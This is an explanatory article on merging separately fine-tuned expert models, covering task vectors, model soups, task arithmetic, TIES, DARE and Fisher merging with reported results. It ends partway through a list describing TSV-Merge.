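# Merging Separately Trained Expert Models into One: Methods, Evidence and Knowledge Loss

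## What merging means and what a merged model is compared with

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so merging can add or average them position by position.

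Most people who train a large network start with one that a company or laboratory has already trained on a very broad collection of data. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on something narrower, such as medical questions or computer code. The shared starting model is called the base model, and each fine-tuned copy is called an expert. "Expert" means only that the copy was trained on one domain, task or share of the data, so an expert may still be mediocre.

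Experts with the same architecture accumulate for several reasons. A hospital may be allowed to release a model but not the records it was trained on. *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (Ruan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing stock of public models whose training data stay closed because of privacy or property rights, so nobody can train one model on all of it. Teams also work in parallel, and a single team often fine-tunes the same base model many times with different settings. The public repository Hugging Face hosts over a million models, according to *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026). *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reports that merged models make up roughly 30% of those on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

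Fine-tuning also needs fewer resources than it once did. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, introduced in *LoRA* by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), the base model's weights stay frozen. Training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, for each large weight matrix W₀, and the network computes with W₀ + BA. The inner dimension of the thin matrices, called the rank, can be as low as one or two even when W₀ has thousands of rows. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this shrank the file for one expert from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred experts plus one copy of the base model then take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the thin matrices.

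### Four ways to get one system

Merging takes the fewest computing resources to run. It turns n experts into one network the size of a single expert, and answering a question takes one pass through that network.

Ensembling keeps the experts separate and averages their outputs. Each expert assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system chooses the next token from the average of those probabilities. This requires n passes for every token, but the experts' weights don't need to be compatible because the system never mixes them.

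Routing sends each question to the expert that suits it. This takes one pass plus the computation needed to choose the expert, but all the experts have to stay in storage, and the choice can be wrong. Lotfi and colleagues use "routing" more broadly for any merge whose proportions change with the input, with picking a single expert as the extreme case. A learned router of this kind grows with the number of experts and can have more parameters than the LoRA experts themselves. Mixture-of-experts models build such a router into the network.

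Joint training means training one model on all the data together instead of training separate experts. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than a merged model, but producing it requires a training run on all the data, which must first be gathered in one place. That may be impossible if some of the data is private.

With LoRA, a server can hold many adapters (the thin matrices) over one copy of the base model and use them side by side. Storage is therefore no longer much of an argument against ensembling or routing, though ensembling still needs n passes.

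Lotfi and colleagues compared routing, ensembling and merging on a library of 256 LoRA experts, all fine-tuned from Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on different tasks from a public collection called Flan v2. For most of the comparisons they used ten experts, each retrained on a cluster of similar tasks. They measured the loss on all 256 tasks without telling the system which task a question came from. A learned router had the lowest loss. Ensembling came next, despite needing extra passes through the model. Merging, which takes little computation to run, had the highest loss, even when they trained the merging proportions.

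### The task vector and the general merge

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the field its basic object. An expert's task vector is its weights minus the base model's weights:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for all the weights of the base model and θᵢ for those of expert i. The task vector lists, weight by weight, how far fine-tuning moved the model and in which direction. Most merging methods start from the same sum, which *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes in its general form:

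θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The numbers λ are the merging coefficients. With a single expert and a coefficient of one, the sum gives back that expert. With n experts and every coefficient equal to 1/n, the base model cancels out, leaving the plain average of the experts' weights, as in a model soup. In general, the base model's weights are multiplied by one minus the sum of the coefficients. If two experts each get a coefficient of one, as in the simplest task arithmetic, the merged weights are θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀, which does not lie between the two experts.

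Ilharco and colleagues choose the coefficients by trying values on held-out validation data, so a merge that needs no further training may still need some examples from each domain.

For a LoRA expert, the task vector of each layer is the product BA, and there are two ways to average it. Averaging the products follows the formula above. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately is cheaper but gives a different model. For two experts it yields

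½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + ¼(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each expert's own change now counts for a quarter instead of a half, and two cross products appear that neither training run produced. Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless measured similar losses for both, which they put down to their experts having started from the same initial matrices. (Practitioners also say "merging" for the routine step of adding one adapter's BA into W₀ before use. That step removes the adapter's running cost and combines no experts.)

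### Why the experts need a shared starting model

The weights of any two networks of the same shape can be averaged, but the result is often useless. Researchers usually explain this with a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) calls a low point and the bowl around it a basin. The average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between them, so averaging is safe only if the loss stays low along that line.

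Linear mode connectivity is the property that loss does not rise along this line. The loss barrier measures how far a pair of models falls short of it. In the definition used in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), the barrier is the largest value, over all mixing proportions α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

that is, the loss of the mixed model minus the same mixture of the two models' own losses. Other authors subtract something else. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take the highest error on the line and subtract the mean error of the two ends. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, take the highest loss and subtract the loss of the worse end. All three agree when the two ends are equally good. Suppose they are not: the loss climbs steadily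 from 1.0 at one end to 2.0 at the other and passes through 1.6 in the middle, where it bulges most. The barrier is then 0.1 by the formula above, 0.5 by Frankle's rule and zero by Song and Zheng's. Experts from different domains rarely have equal loss on the same test data, so "no barrier" between them depends on the definition.

Frankle and colleagues ran the basic experiment on image classifiers. They made two copies of one randomly initialised network, trained both on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points on the line between their weights. For every network but the smallest, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, although both trained copies worked well. This rise disappeared when they trained the network before copying it, for 3% of training with a small network and 20% with a larger one.

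Experts fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model share a much longer period of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of image models from the same pre-trained weights and found no barrier between them. Pairs trained on the same images from random weights had clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights. The pre-trained pairs also stayed closer together. On one set of photographs, the distance between their weights was 193, compared with 815 for the pairs trained from random weights.

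The order of the neurons is part of the explanation. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change a network's behaviour. So one network may have its edge detector in position one and its colour detector in position two while another has them reversed, and averaging the networks gives two neurons that are each half edge detector and half colour detector. Fine-tuning from a common model largely keeps every neuron in its place. But order does not explain everything. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network very early in training, disturbed one copy slightly and trained both on in exactly the same way. Changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier, and reordering the neurons afterwards did not lower it. They concluded that the copies had learned different functions.

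Averaging independently trained networks usually fails, but it can sometimes work. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that widening the layers steadily improves the average of two such networks until it matches the originals, without reordering their neurons. For networks of ordinary width, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still describes a severe barrier at the midpoint as common, and says the usual remedy is shared early training or reordering the neurons. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) studies this reordering for independently trained language models.

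Starting from a shared base model does not guarantee low barriers either. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found large barriers between some pairs of text classifiers fine-tuned for the same task. The models formed clusters, with large barriers between clusters but not within them, and the clusters differed in how they handled specially built test sentences. More pre-training does not always lower the barriers. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved at different stages of pre-training, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the tasks.

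All these tests use two models trained for the same task. For experts on different tasks, Lotfi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of connectivity. The loss may stay low on a mixture of both tasks' data, or on each task alone. In their pairs of experts, the loss stayed low on the mixture, but giving each question to the right expert still worked better than any model on the line between the two experts.

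### The reference points

The losses below are invented to illustrate the gap between those two results. They are for a medical expert and a legal expert fine-tuned from one base model, and for a merge of the two.

| Model | Loss on medicine | Loss on law | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical expert | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Legal expert | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Average expert | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
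| Each expert on its own domain | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Joint training | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Merged model | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Whether merging worked here depends on which row the merged model is compared with. It beats the base model, which means only that some of the fine-tuning survived. It beats the average expert, which is the mean of the experts' losses on the same test data. That average is easy to beat when the domains differ, because every expert is tested mostly on material it never trained on. The merged model also beats the best single expert, here the medical one, which is the model to deploy if only one expert could be kept. But a doctor who switched from the medical expert to the merged model would see the loss on medical text rise from 1.0 to 1.5.

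Comparing a merged model with each expert on that expert's own domain reveals this loss of knowledge. Lotfi and colleagues call this comparison the oracle because it assumes that the domain of every question is known. Ilharco and colleagues divide the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of that task's expert, so 100% means the merged model matches the expert. Models made by adding pairs of task vectors from eight image classification tasks scored 98.9% on average, and the best model made from all eight scored 91.2%.

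A merged model can beat the oracle in a domain simply because the expert trained on that domain was weak. In the library that Lotfi and colleagues studied, 58 of the 256 experts were not the best available model on the task they had trained on.

Comparing a merged model with a jointly trained one tests whether it would have been better not to split the work. The jointly trained model is also the only other single model in the comparison that draws on all the experts' data. A merged model may beat a single expert because it draws on more examples, an advantage it does not have over a model trained jointly on the same examples. The comparison also depends on how the joint model was trained. In the Phi-2 experiments, merging the ten experts with equal coefficients performed worse than every form of ensembling but not worse than a single LoRA trained jointly on all 256 tasks. Given what Thinking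 Machines found about capacity, one adapter may have been too small for that much data, and joint training of all the weights might have produced a stronger baseline.

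## Model soups and task arithmetic

Model soups average the weights of several experts trained for the same task, while task arithmetic adds together the weight changes from training experts for different tasks. Overlapping teams centred on the University of Washington introduced both methods in 2022, building on earlier work on averaging weights within a single task.

### Averaging before 2022

Training normally ends with whatever weights the last step produced. Stochastic weight averaging replaces them with the average of several points along one training run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, worked with stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and practitioners usually shrink it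 towards the end so that the weights settle. Izmailov and colleagues took a trained or nearly trained network and kept training it with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. At the end of every pass through the data they saved a copy and updated a running average,

w(average) ← (n · w(average) + w) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of copies already in the average. Ten such passes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on three networks. Maps of the error around the weights suggested a reason: the moving weights stayed near the edge of a region of good settings, and their average fell closer to its centre. The loss on the training data was often slightly higher there, but the error on new images was lower.

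Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged only two points, the base model and its fine-tuned copy. They called the method WiSE-FT. Their main base model was CLIP, which learned from images and captions collected on the web. CLIP can classify a picture without any fine-tuning, by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits it best. The base model is therefore already useful, and fine-tuning can damage what it does well. WiSE-FT moves part of the way back:

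θ(merged) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ = θ₀ + ατ

The second form, which Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, point out, shows that the method scales a single task vector by α.

Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%. Its average accuracy on five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and photographs of objects in unusual scenes, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. A model with weights halfway between the original and fine-tuned ones did better than either, reaching 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other five sets. Choosing the best α separately for each measure added at most another half point, so the researchers recommended α = 0.5 as a default. In this case, halving the change made by fine-tuning did not reduce the expert's accuracy on its own task.

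### Model soups

Teams that fine-tune a model usually do so many times with different settings, keep the copy with the best score on held-out data and delete the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the copies instead. The uniform soup is the plain average of all of them. The greedy soup selects its ingredients as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model repeatedly on one task, varying settings such as the learning rate, the length of training and the random distortions applied to the training images.
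2. Measure each copy's accuracy on validation data that none of them trained on, and sort the copies from best to worst.
3. Put the best copy in the soup.
4. Add the next copy on the list, average the weights of everything now in the soup and measure the validation accuracy again.
5. Keep the new copy if the accuracy has not fallen, otherwise take it out, and continue to the end of the list.

The soup starts from the best copy, and no change that lowers the validation score is kept, so it can't score below that copy on the validation data. It could still score lower on other data.

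In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings. They held back about 2% of the training images for validation. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 models. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes the same five related test sets as the WiSE-FT experiments.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five related test sets |
|---|---|---|
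| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup beat the best of the 72 single models by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by almost three points on the other test sets. All the models trained on the same images, so extra data can't explain the gain. An ensemble that picked its members greedily did better than the soup on ImageNet but worse on the other test sets.

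With ALIGN, a similar image-and-caption model, the greedy soup kept five of 12 copies and gained 0.5 points. The team then fine-tuned ViT-G, a much larger image model, 58 times. A soup of 14 copies reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, while the copy with the best validation score reached 90.72%. On the five related test sets, the soup averaged 85.02% and the single copy 84.38%. Gains on text were smaller. In what the researchers called preliminary experiments with the language models BERT and T5 on four classification tasks, the greedy soup matched or slightly beat the best single model.

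Soups do not share every advantage of ensembles. Ensembles tend to be well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Averaging the outputs of 20 CLIP models that differed only in random seed improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not.

#### Why the greedy soup rejects high learning rates

The uniform soup in the table did worse on ImageNet than the best single model. Wortsman and colleagues found that uniform soups beat the best single model only when every ingredient was accurate, and high learning rates were the main reason some were not. Training at a high rate takes large steps, which can move a copy so far from the base model that it leaves the low-error basin it shares with the others. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of CLIP at a moderate rate and another at a rate ten times higher, the error rose along the line between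 the two copies' weights.

The greedy procedure tends to exclude copies trained at very high learning rates, without checking the rates or measuring barriers. These copies tend to be less accurate on their own, so they come late in the list, and averaging them in tends to lower validation accuracy. Copies trained at very low rates stay so close together that averaging them changes little, and their soups were mediocre. The researchers also measured the angle between pairs of task vectors, leaving out the highest rates. The wider the angle, the more the averaged model's accuracy exceeded the mean accuracy of the two models. Models that average well therefore differ from one another but stay in the same basin.

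Soups remain in use. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that an unevenly weighted soup, with ingredients chosen by benchmark category, achieved the best result on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well language models use software tools. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) averages the models produced by several attempts to make a language model forget something, instead of tuning repeatedly. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tries to get the robustness of a soup from a single fine-tuned copy, and still uses soups as a baseline.

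### Why different tasks need a different sum

Suppose a task needs one weight to rise by 1.0 from its value in the base model. Four training runs raise it by 1.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 0.7, because each run sees the data in a different order or uses different settings. Averaging the four models raises the weight by 1.0, because the runs' errors (+0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.3) cancel and leave the change they share. Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but their average tends to shrink as more models are added to the soup.

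Now suppose the four experts come from different domains and each domain depends on a different weight. Each expert raises its own weight by 1.0 and changes the others slightly.

| Weight needed for | Medical expert | Legal expert | Code expert | Chemistry expert | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.25 | +1.0 |
| Law | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.25 | +1.0 |
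| Code | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +0.15 | +0.6 |

Averaging still cancels some of the disturbance, but it also cuts each expert's change to a quarter, because the other three experts make no similar change. With K experts, 1/K of each change remains. Adding the changes restores both their full size and the disturbance, so the code weight now overshoots by 0.4 and the chemistry weight falls short by 0.4. A merging coefficient between 1/K and 1 is a compromise between experts that are too weak and experts that disturb each other too much.

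Fine-tuning a model on one task often lowers its accuracy on others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on each of eight image tasks in turn. On average, accuracy on the trained task rose from 48.3% to 90.5%, while accuracy on the other seven fell from 48.3% to 38.0%.

Model soups had already provided some evidence that models fine-tuned on different tasks can be usefully averaged. In a side experiment, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the CLIP base model with copies fine-tuned on six image datasets. The averaged model was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than CLIP on a seventh dataset, which none of the copies had trained on. This comparison with the base model does not show how much of each copy's ability on its own task remained after averaging.

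### Task arithmetic

Ilharco and colleagues defined three operations on task vectors:

- Addition, to combine abilities: θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)
- Negation, to remove an ability or behaviour: θ₀ − λτ
- Analogy, to reach a task D that relates to C as B relates to A: θ₀ + λ(τ_C + τ_B − τ_A)

For addition, the researchers scaled the whole sum by one coefficient and tried the 21 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A separate coefficient for each expert might have done better, but with eight experts the same grid would contain about 38 billion combinations. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many cases, well above the 0.125 that gives a plain average of eight experts and well below the 1 that gives the full sum. The best value still varied a good deal between sets of tasks, and the researchers advised tuning it each time.

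#### Addition

The eight image tasks included recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite images. Merged pairs nearly matched the separate experts, but the best model built from the eight experts kept only 91.2% of their accuracy, compared with 99.4% for joint training on the same tasks. These percentages make every method look better than it is, because the CLIP base model already had roughly 54% to 69% of the experts' accuracy before any fine-tuning, depending on its size.

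Ilharco and colleagues also found that the best combination often omitted some of the available task vectors. For language models, they merged pairs drawn from six T5 experts published by others on Hugging Face and trained for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. The merged models kept 96.7% of the experts' performance on average, and a few beat the experts.

The researchers suggested that addition works because the task vectors are nearly orthogonal, or point in almost unrelated directions, as in the table of four domains. The most similar vectors came from related tasks, such as the two sets of digit images. Song and Zheng describe near-orthogonality as a critical assumption of the method but not a guarantee, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights, so two changes that are harmless separately may interact. High learning rates hurt here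 as well. As the rate rose, a merged model lost accuracy faster than the individual experts did.

The 2022 results for addition hold for a few tasks but not for many. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested plain task arithmetic on sets of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The base model's score varies across the sets because their tasks differ.

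| CLIP model | Tasks | Base model | Task arithmetic | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | 8 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 90.4 |
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | 14 | 56.9 | 65.3 | 89.3 |
| Smaller (ViT-B/32) | 20 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 89.8 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 8 | 69.8 | 85.0 | 94.3 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 14 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 93.4 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 20 | 65.6 | 74.0 | 93.5 |

With eight tasks, the smaller merged model kept a little over half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and with 20 tasks it kept about a seventh. The larger model kept about 62% with eight tasks and about 30% with 20. To reduce this loss, later methods such as TIES and DARE edit the task vectors before adding them.

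#### Negation

To remove a behaviour, Ilharco and colleagues first trained a model to show more of it, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the base model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model, on online comments with high toxicity scores, which raised the share of its outputs classed as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting this task vector lowered the base model's share to 0.8%.

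Subtracting too much of the task vector would have made the model less fluent, so they used the largest coefficient that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 of the base model's. Perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probability to the words that actually follow, went from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments was less effective, leaving 1.8% of outputs toxic at a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the direction of the task vector mattered. Subtraction reduced toxicity less in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the toxic share fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

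They applied the same method to the eight image tasks and used ImageNet to measure the effect on the model's other abilities. They chose the largest coefficient that kept at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy. For the larger CLIP model, average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

A model can score poorly on a task and still retain knowledge of it. The negated model classified handwritten digits correctly 2.7% of the time, while guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. To score so far below chance, it must still respond to differences between the digits, so negation moved its answers away from the right ones without fully erasing its ability to tell digits apart.

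Negation also lowered accuracy only slightly where fine-tuning had brought little improvement. Ilharco and colleagues concluded that the method suits behaviours that the base model does not already show strongly.

#### Analogy

Task vectors can be combined by analogy to build an expert for a task that has no labelled data. Ilharco and colleagues built a T5 model to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using labels only from Yelp reviews. They took the task vector for classifying Yelp reviews, added the vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text and subtracted the one from unlabelled Yelp text. The subtraction was meant to remove what was particular to Yelp. For the middle-sized T5 model, accuracy on Amazon reviews was 92.7%, compared with 90.8% for the Yelp expert used directly and 93.2% for a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews. They tuned one coefficient for the labelled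 task vector and another for the two text vectors, and accuracy was best when the labelled task vector had the larger coefficient.

They also built a classifier for sketches of one group of objects by combining three experts, trained on photographs of that group, photographs of a second group and sketches of the second group. Across all such combinations and three CLIP models, this raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the base model, about as much as fine-tuning on a hundred labelled examples from the missing category. Giving each of the three vectors its own coefficient added another 0.7 points on average but took about 1,000 evaluations instead of ten.

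## Methods that reduce conflicts between experts

Task arithmetic loses more of each expert's improvement as the number of experts grows, because their weight changes interfere with one another. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) distinguished two kinds of interference. In the first, experts change the same weight in opposite directions. If one training run raised a weight by 0.8 and another lowered it by 0.6, adding the changes raises the weight by only 0.2, which suits neither task. In the second, many small changes that serve no purpose add up and offset a useful one. If one expert raised a weight by 0.8 because its task depends on it, and nine others happened to lower it by 0.05 each, the changes sum to 0.35 and average 0.035.

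Most of the weight changes that fine-tuning makes seem to serve no purpose. Yadav and colleagues took experts for eleven language tasks, kept only the largest 20% of each expert's changes and reset every other weight to its value in the base model. Average performance stayed about the same. Some of the remaining changes had opposite signs in different experts, even when only two experts were compared, and these conflicts became more common as the number of experts rose.

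### Trimming and electing signs

TIES, the method Yadav and colleagues built on these findings, merges task vectors in three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect: for each weight, add up the trimmed changes. The sign of the total becomes the sign of the merged change.
3. Average: take the mean of the non-zero changes that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

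The method then multiplies the result by a merging coefficient and adds it to the base model. The example below merges two experts with three weights each and keeps the two largest entries of each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task vector | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second task vector | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| First, trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second, trimmed | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
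| Elected sign | + | none | + |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The two merges differ only in the first weight, where TIES keeps the first expert's full change and discards the second expert's. The merged weight is 1.4 away from its value in the second expert, while the plain average is 0.7 away from both experts' values. TIES therefore helps only if the merge keeps enough of each expert's important changes across the whole network. TIES also chooses the sign by the size of the changes, so it more often keeps the changes of an expert that moved further from the base model, perhaps only because that expert trained for longer.

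The third step also avoids the dilution that plain averaging causes, because a change that only one expert made keeps its full size.

With k and the merging coefficient tuned on validation data, TIES reached 73.6% on the eight image tasks with the smaller CLIP model, compared with 70.1% for task arithmetic, 88.9% for joint training and 90.5% for the separate experts. On seven language tasks with the larger of two T5 models, TIES scored 76.9, task arithmetic 73.3 and joint training 88.1. For use without validation data, Yadav and colleagues proposed keeping 20% of the entries and setting the coefficient to one. This recipe beat task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient in three of four settings but did worse on the smaller T5 model, scoring 69.7 against 73.2.

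Yadav and colleagues also trained a model jointly on the eleven language tasks and replaced the elected signs with the signs of that model's weight changes. The merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, above the separate experts' 71.4 and close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. This shows how much merging depends on the signs, though someone who could train the joint model would have little need to merge.

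### Random dropping

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, removed changes at random instead of by size. Their method, DARE (for "drop and rescale"), sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and enlarges the entries that survive:

τ̂ⱼ = mⱼτⱼ / (1 − p), where mⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

With p = 0.9, a tenth of the changes survive at ten times their size. The expected value of each entry is (1 − p) · τⱼ/(1 − p) + p · 0 = τⱼ, the same as before. A layer's output is a sum of many weights multiplied by their inputs, so its expected value also stays the same, and in a large layer many of the random errors cancel. Experts usually worked almost as well after losing 90% of their changes this way, whereas dropping 30% or 40% without the enlargement noticeably harmed the models. A maths expert with 70 billion weights worked well after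 losing 99% of its changes, but versions with 7 and 13 billion did not.

DARE works only when the weight changes are small, typically under 0.002. Yu and colleagues showed this with a code expert fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with much additional training on code. When they computed the expert's task vector relative to Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, the changes were far larger, and dropping 10% of them cut the share of programming problems solved from 63.4% to zero.

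DARE rarely leaves two experts with changes to the same weight. If it drops 90% of each expert's changes at random, both experts keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time. But DARE preserves the expected value of every change, so it also preserves the expected sum. Opposite changes still cancel on average, and DARE followed by task arithmetic gives a noisy version of the ordinary task arithmetic merge.

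The reported gains fit this reasoning. Yu and colleagues merged experts in following instructions, maths and code, all fine-tuned from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. Their largest headline gain, 19.57%, came from the programming test MBPP, on which the code expert solved 27.6% of problems and a DARE merge of the instruction and code experts solved 33.0%. The same merge without DARE solved 32.4%, and the instruction expert alone solved 34.0%. In a merge of all three experts, DARE raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 18.3% to 23.2%, but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 58.5% to 56.5%. The maths expert alone scored 64.2% on GSM8K.

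### Weighting by importance

TIES measures a change by its size, but a large change to one weight may matter less than a small change to another. Fisher merging, which Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, introduced before TIES and DARE, estimates importance directly. It measures how strongly an expert's predictions respond when a weight moves, using a quantity called the Fisher information:

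Fᵢⱼ = average over inputs x and answers y of (∂ log pᵢ(y | x) / ∂θⱼ)²

Here pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives to answer y. The inputs come from the expert's training data, and the answers are drawn from the expert's own predictions. Each merged weight is an average in which the more sensitive experts count for more:

θⱼ(merged) = Σᵢ λᵢFᵢⱼθᵢⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢFᵢⱼ

In the earlier example, one expert raised a weight by 0.8 and another lowered it by 0.6. If the weight's importance is 9 in the first expert and 1 in the second, and the two λ are equal, the merged change is (9 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6)/10 = 0.66. If the importances are swapped, it is −0.46, so with this method the smaller change can determine the direction of the merged change.

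The formula has a basis in probability. Matena and Raffel represent each expert's knowledge of a weight as a bell curve centred on the trained value, narrow if the weight is important and wide if it is not. The merged value is the one most probable under all the curves together. If every curve has the same width, that value is the plain average. They treat each weight separately because fully modelling how weights interact would require a number for every pair of weights.

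Estimating each parameter's importance takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples, and storing the estimates takes as much space as another copy of the model. Matena and Raffel merged five copies of BERT fine-tuned for the same task, and reported that Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three datasets they tried and performed about as well as an ensemble of the five. Yadav and colleagues obtained weaker results for experts on different tasks. On the eight image tasks, Fisher merging reached 68.3%, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging and 70.1% for task arithmetic.

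In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) avoided the extra computation by estimating importance from the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps for every weight. They scored each change by ½F(Δθ)², where F is the weight's estimated importance and Δθ is its change from the base model. They then reset the low-scoring weights to their base-model values and averaged the remaining changes by importance. In their merges of Llama 3.1 experts, most of the gain came from the resetting. They also found that separately trained experts have very similar patterns of importance. When a weight is equally important in two experts, Fisher merging reduces to the plain average, which helps explain why the weighting contributed less.

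### Separating directions

All the methods so far treat a network as a long list of unrelated numbers. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, points out that if the entries of every task vector were shuffled in the same way, TIES would produce the same merged entries in the shuffled order, so it makes no use of how weights work together in rows and columns.

A layer's weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition breaks the change that fine-tuning made to that matrix, Δ, into simple parts:

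Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern to the output, u, with strength σ. These patterns are called singular directions. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and a few parts usually account for most of the change. Experts that changed entirely different weights can still share an input direction, and any input containing it then triggers both changes. In a simplified case with one direction per expert, Gargiulo and colleagues showed that the interaction is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the directions. The interaction, which may help or harm, is zero when the directions are perpendicular and greatest when they are parallel.

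Xia found that the task vectors of eight CLIP experts, treated as plain lists of numbers, had an average cosine of only 0.083. But the 16 strongest input directions of one expert overlapped with those of another more than eight times as much as random directions would. This qualifies the suggestion by Ilharco and colleagues that task vectors add well because they are nearly orthogonal.

TSV-Merge, from Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, turns the experts' directions away from one another. *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026), which extends the method for speech recognition, gives the steps for each weight matrix:

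1. Decompose each expert's change into its singular directions.
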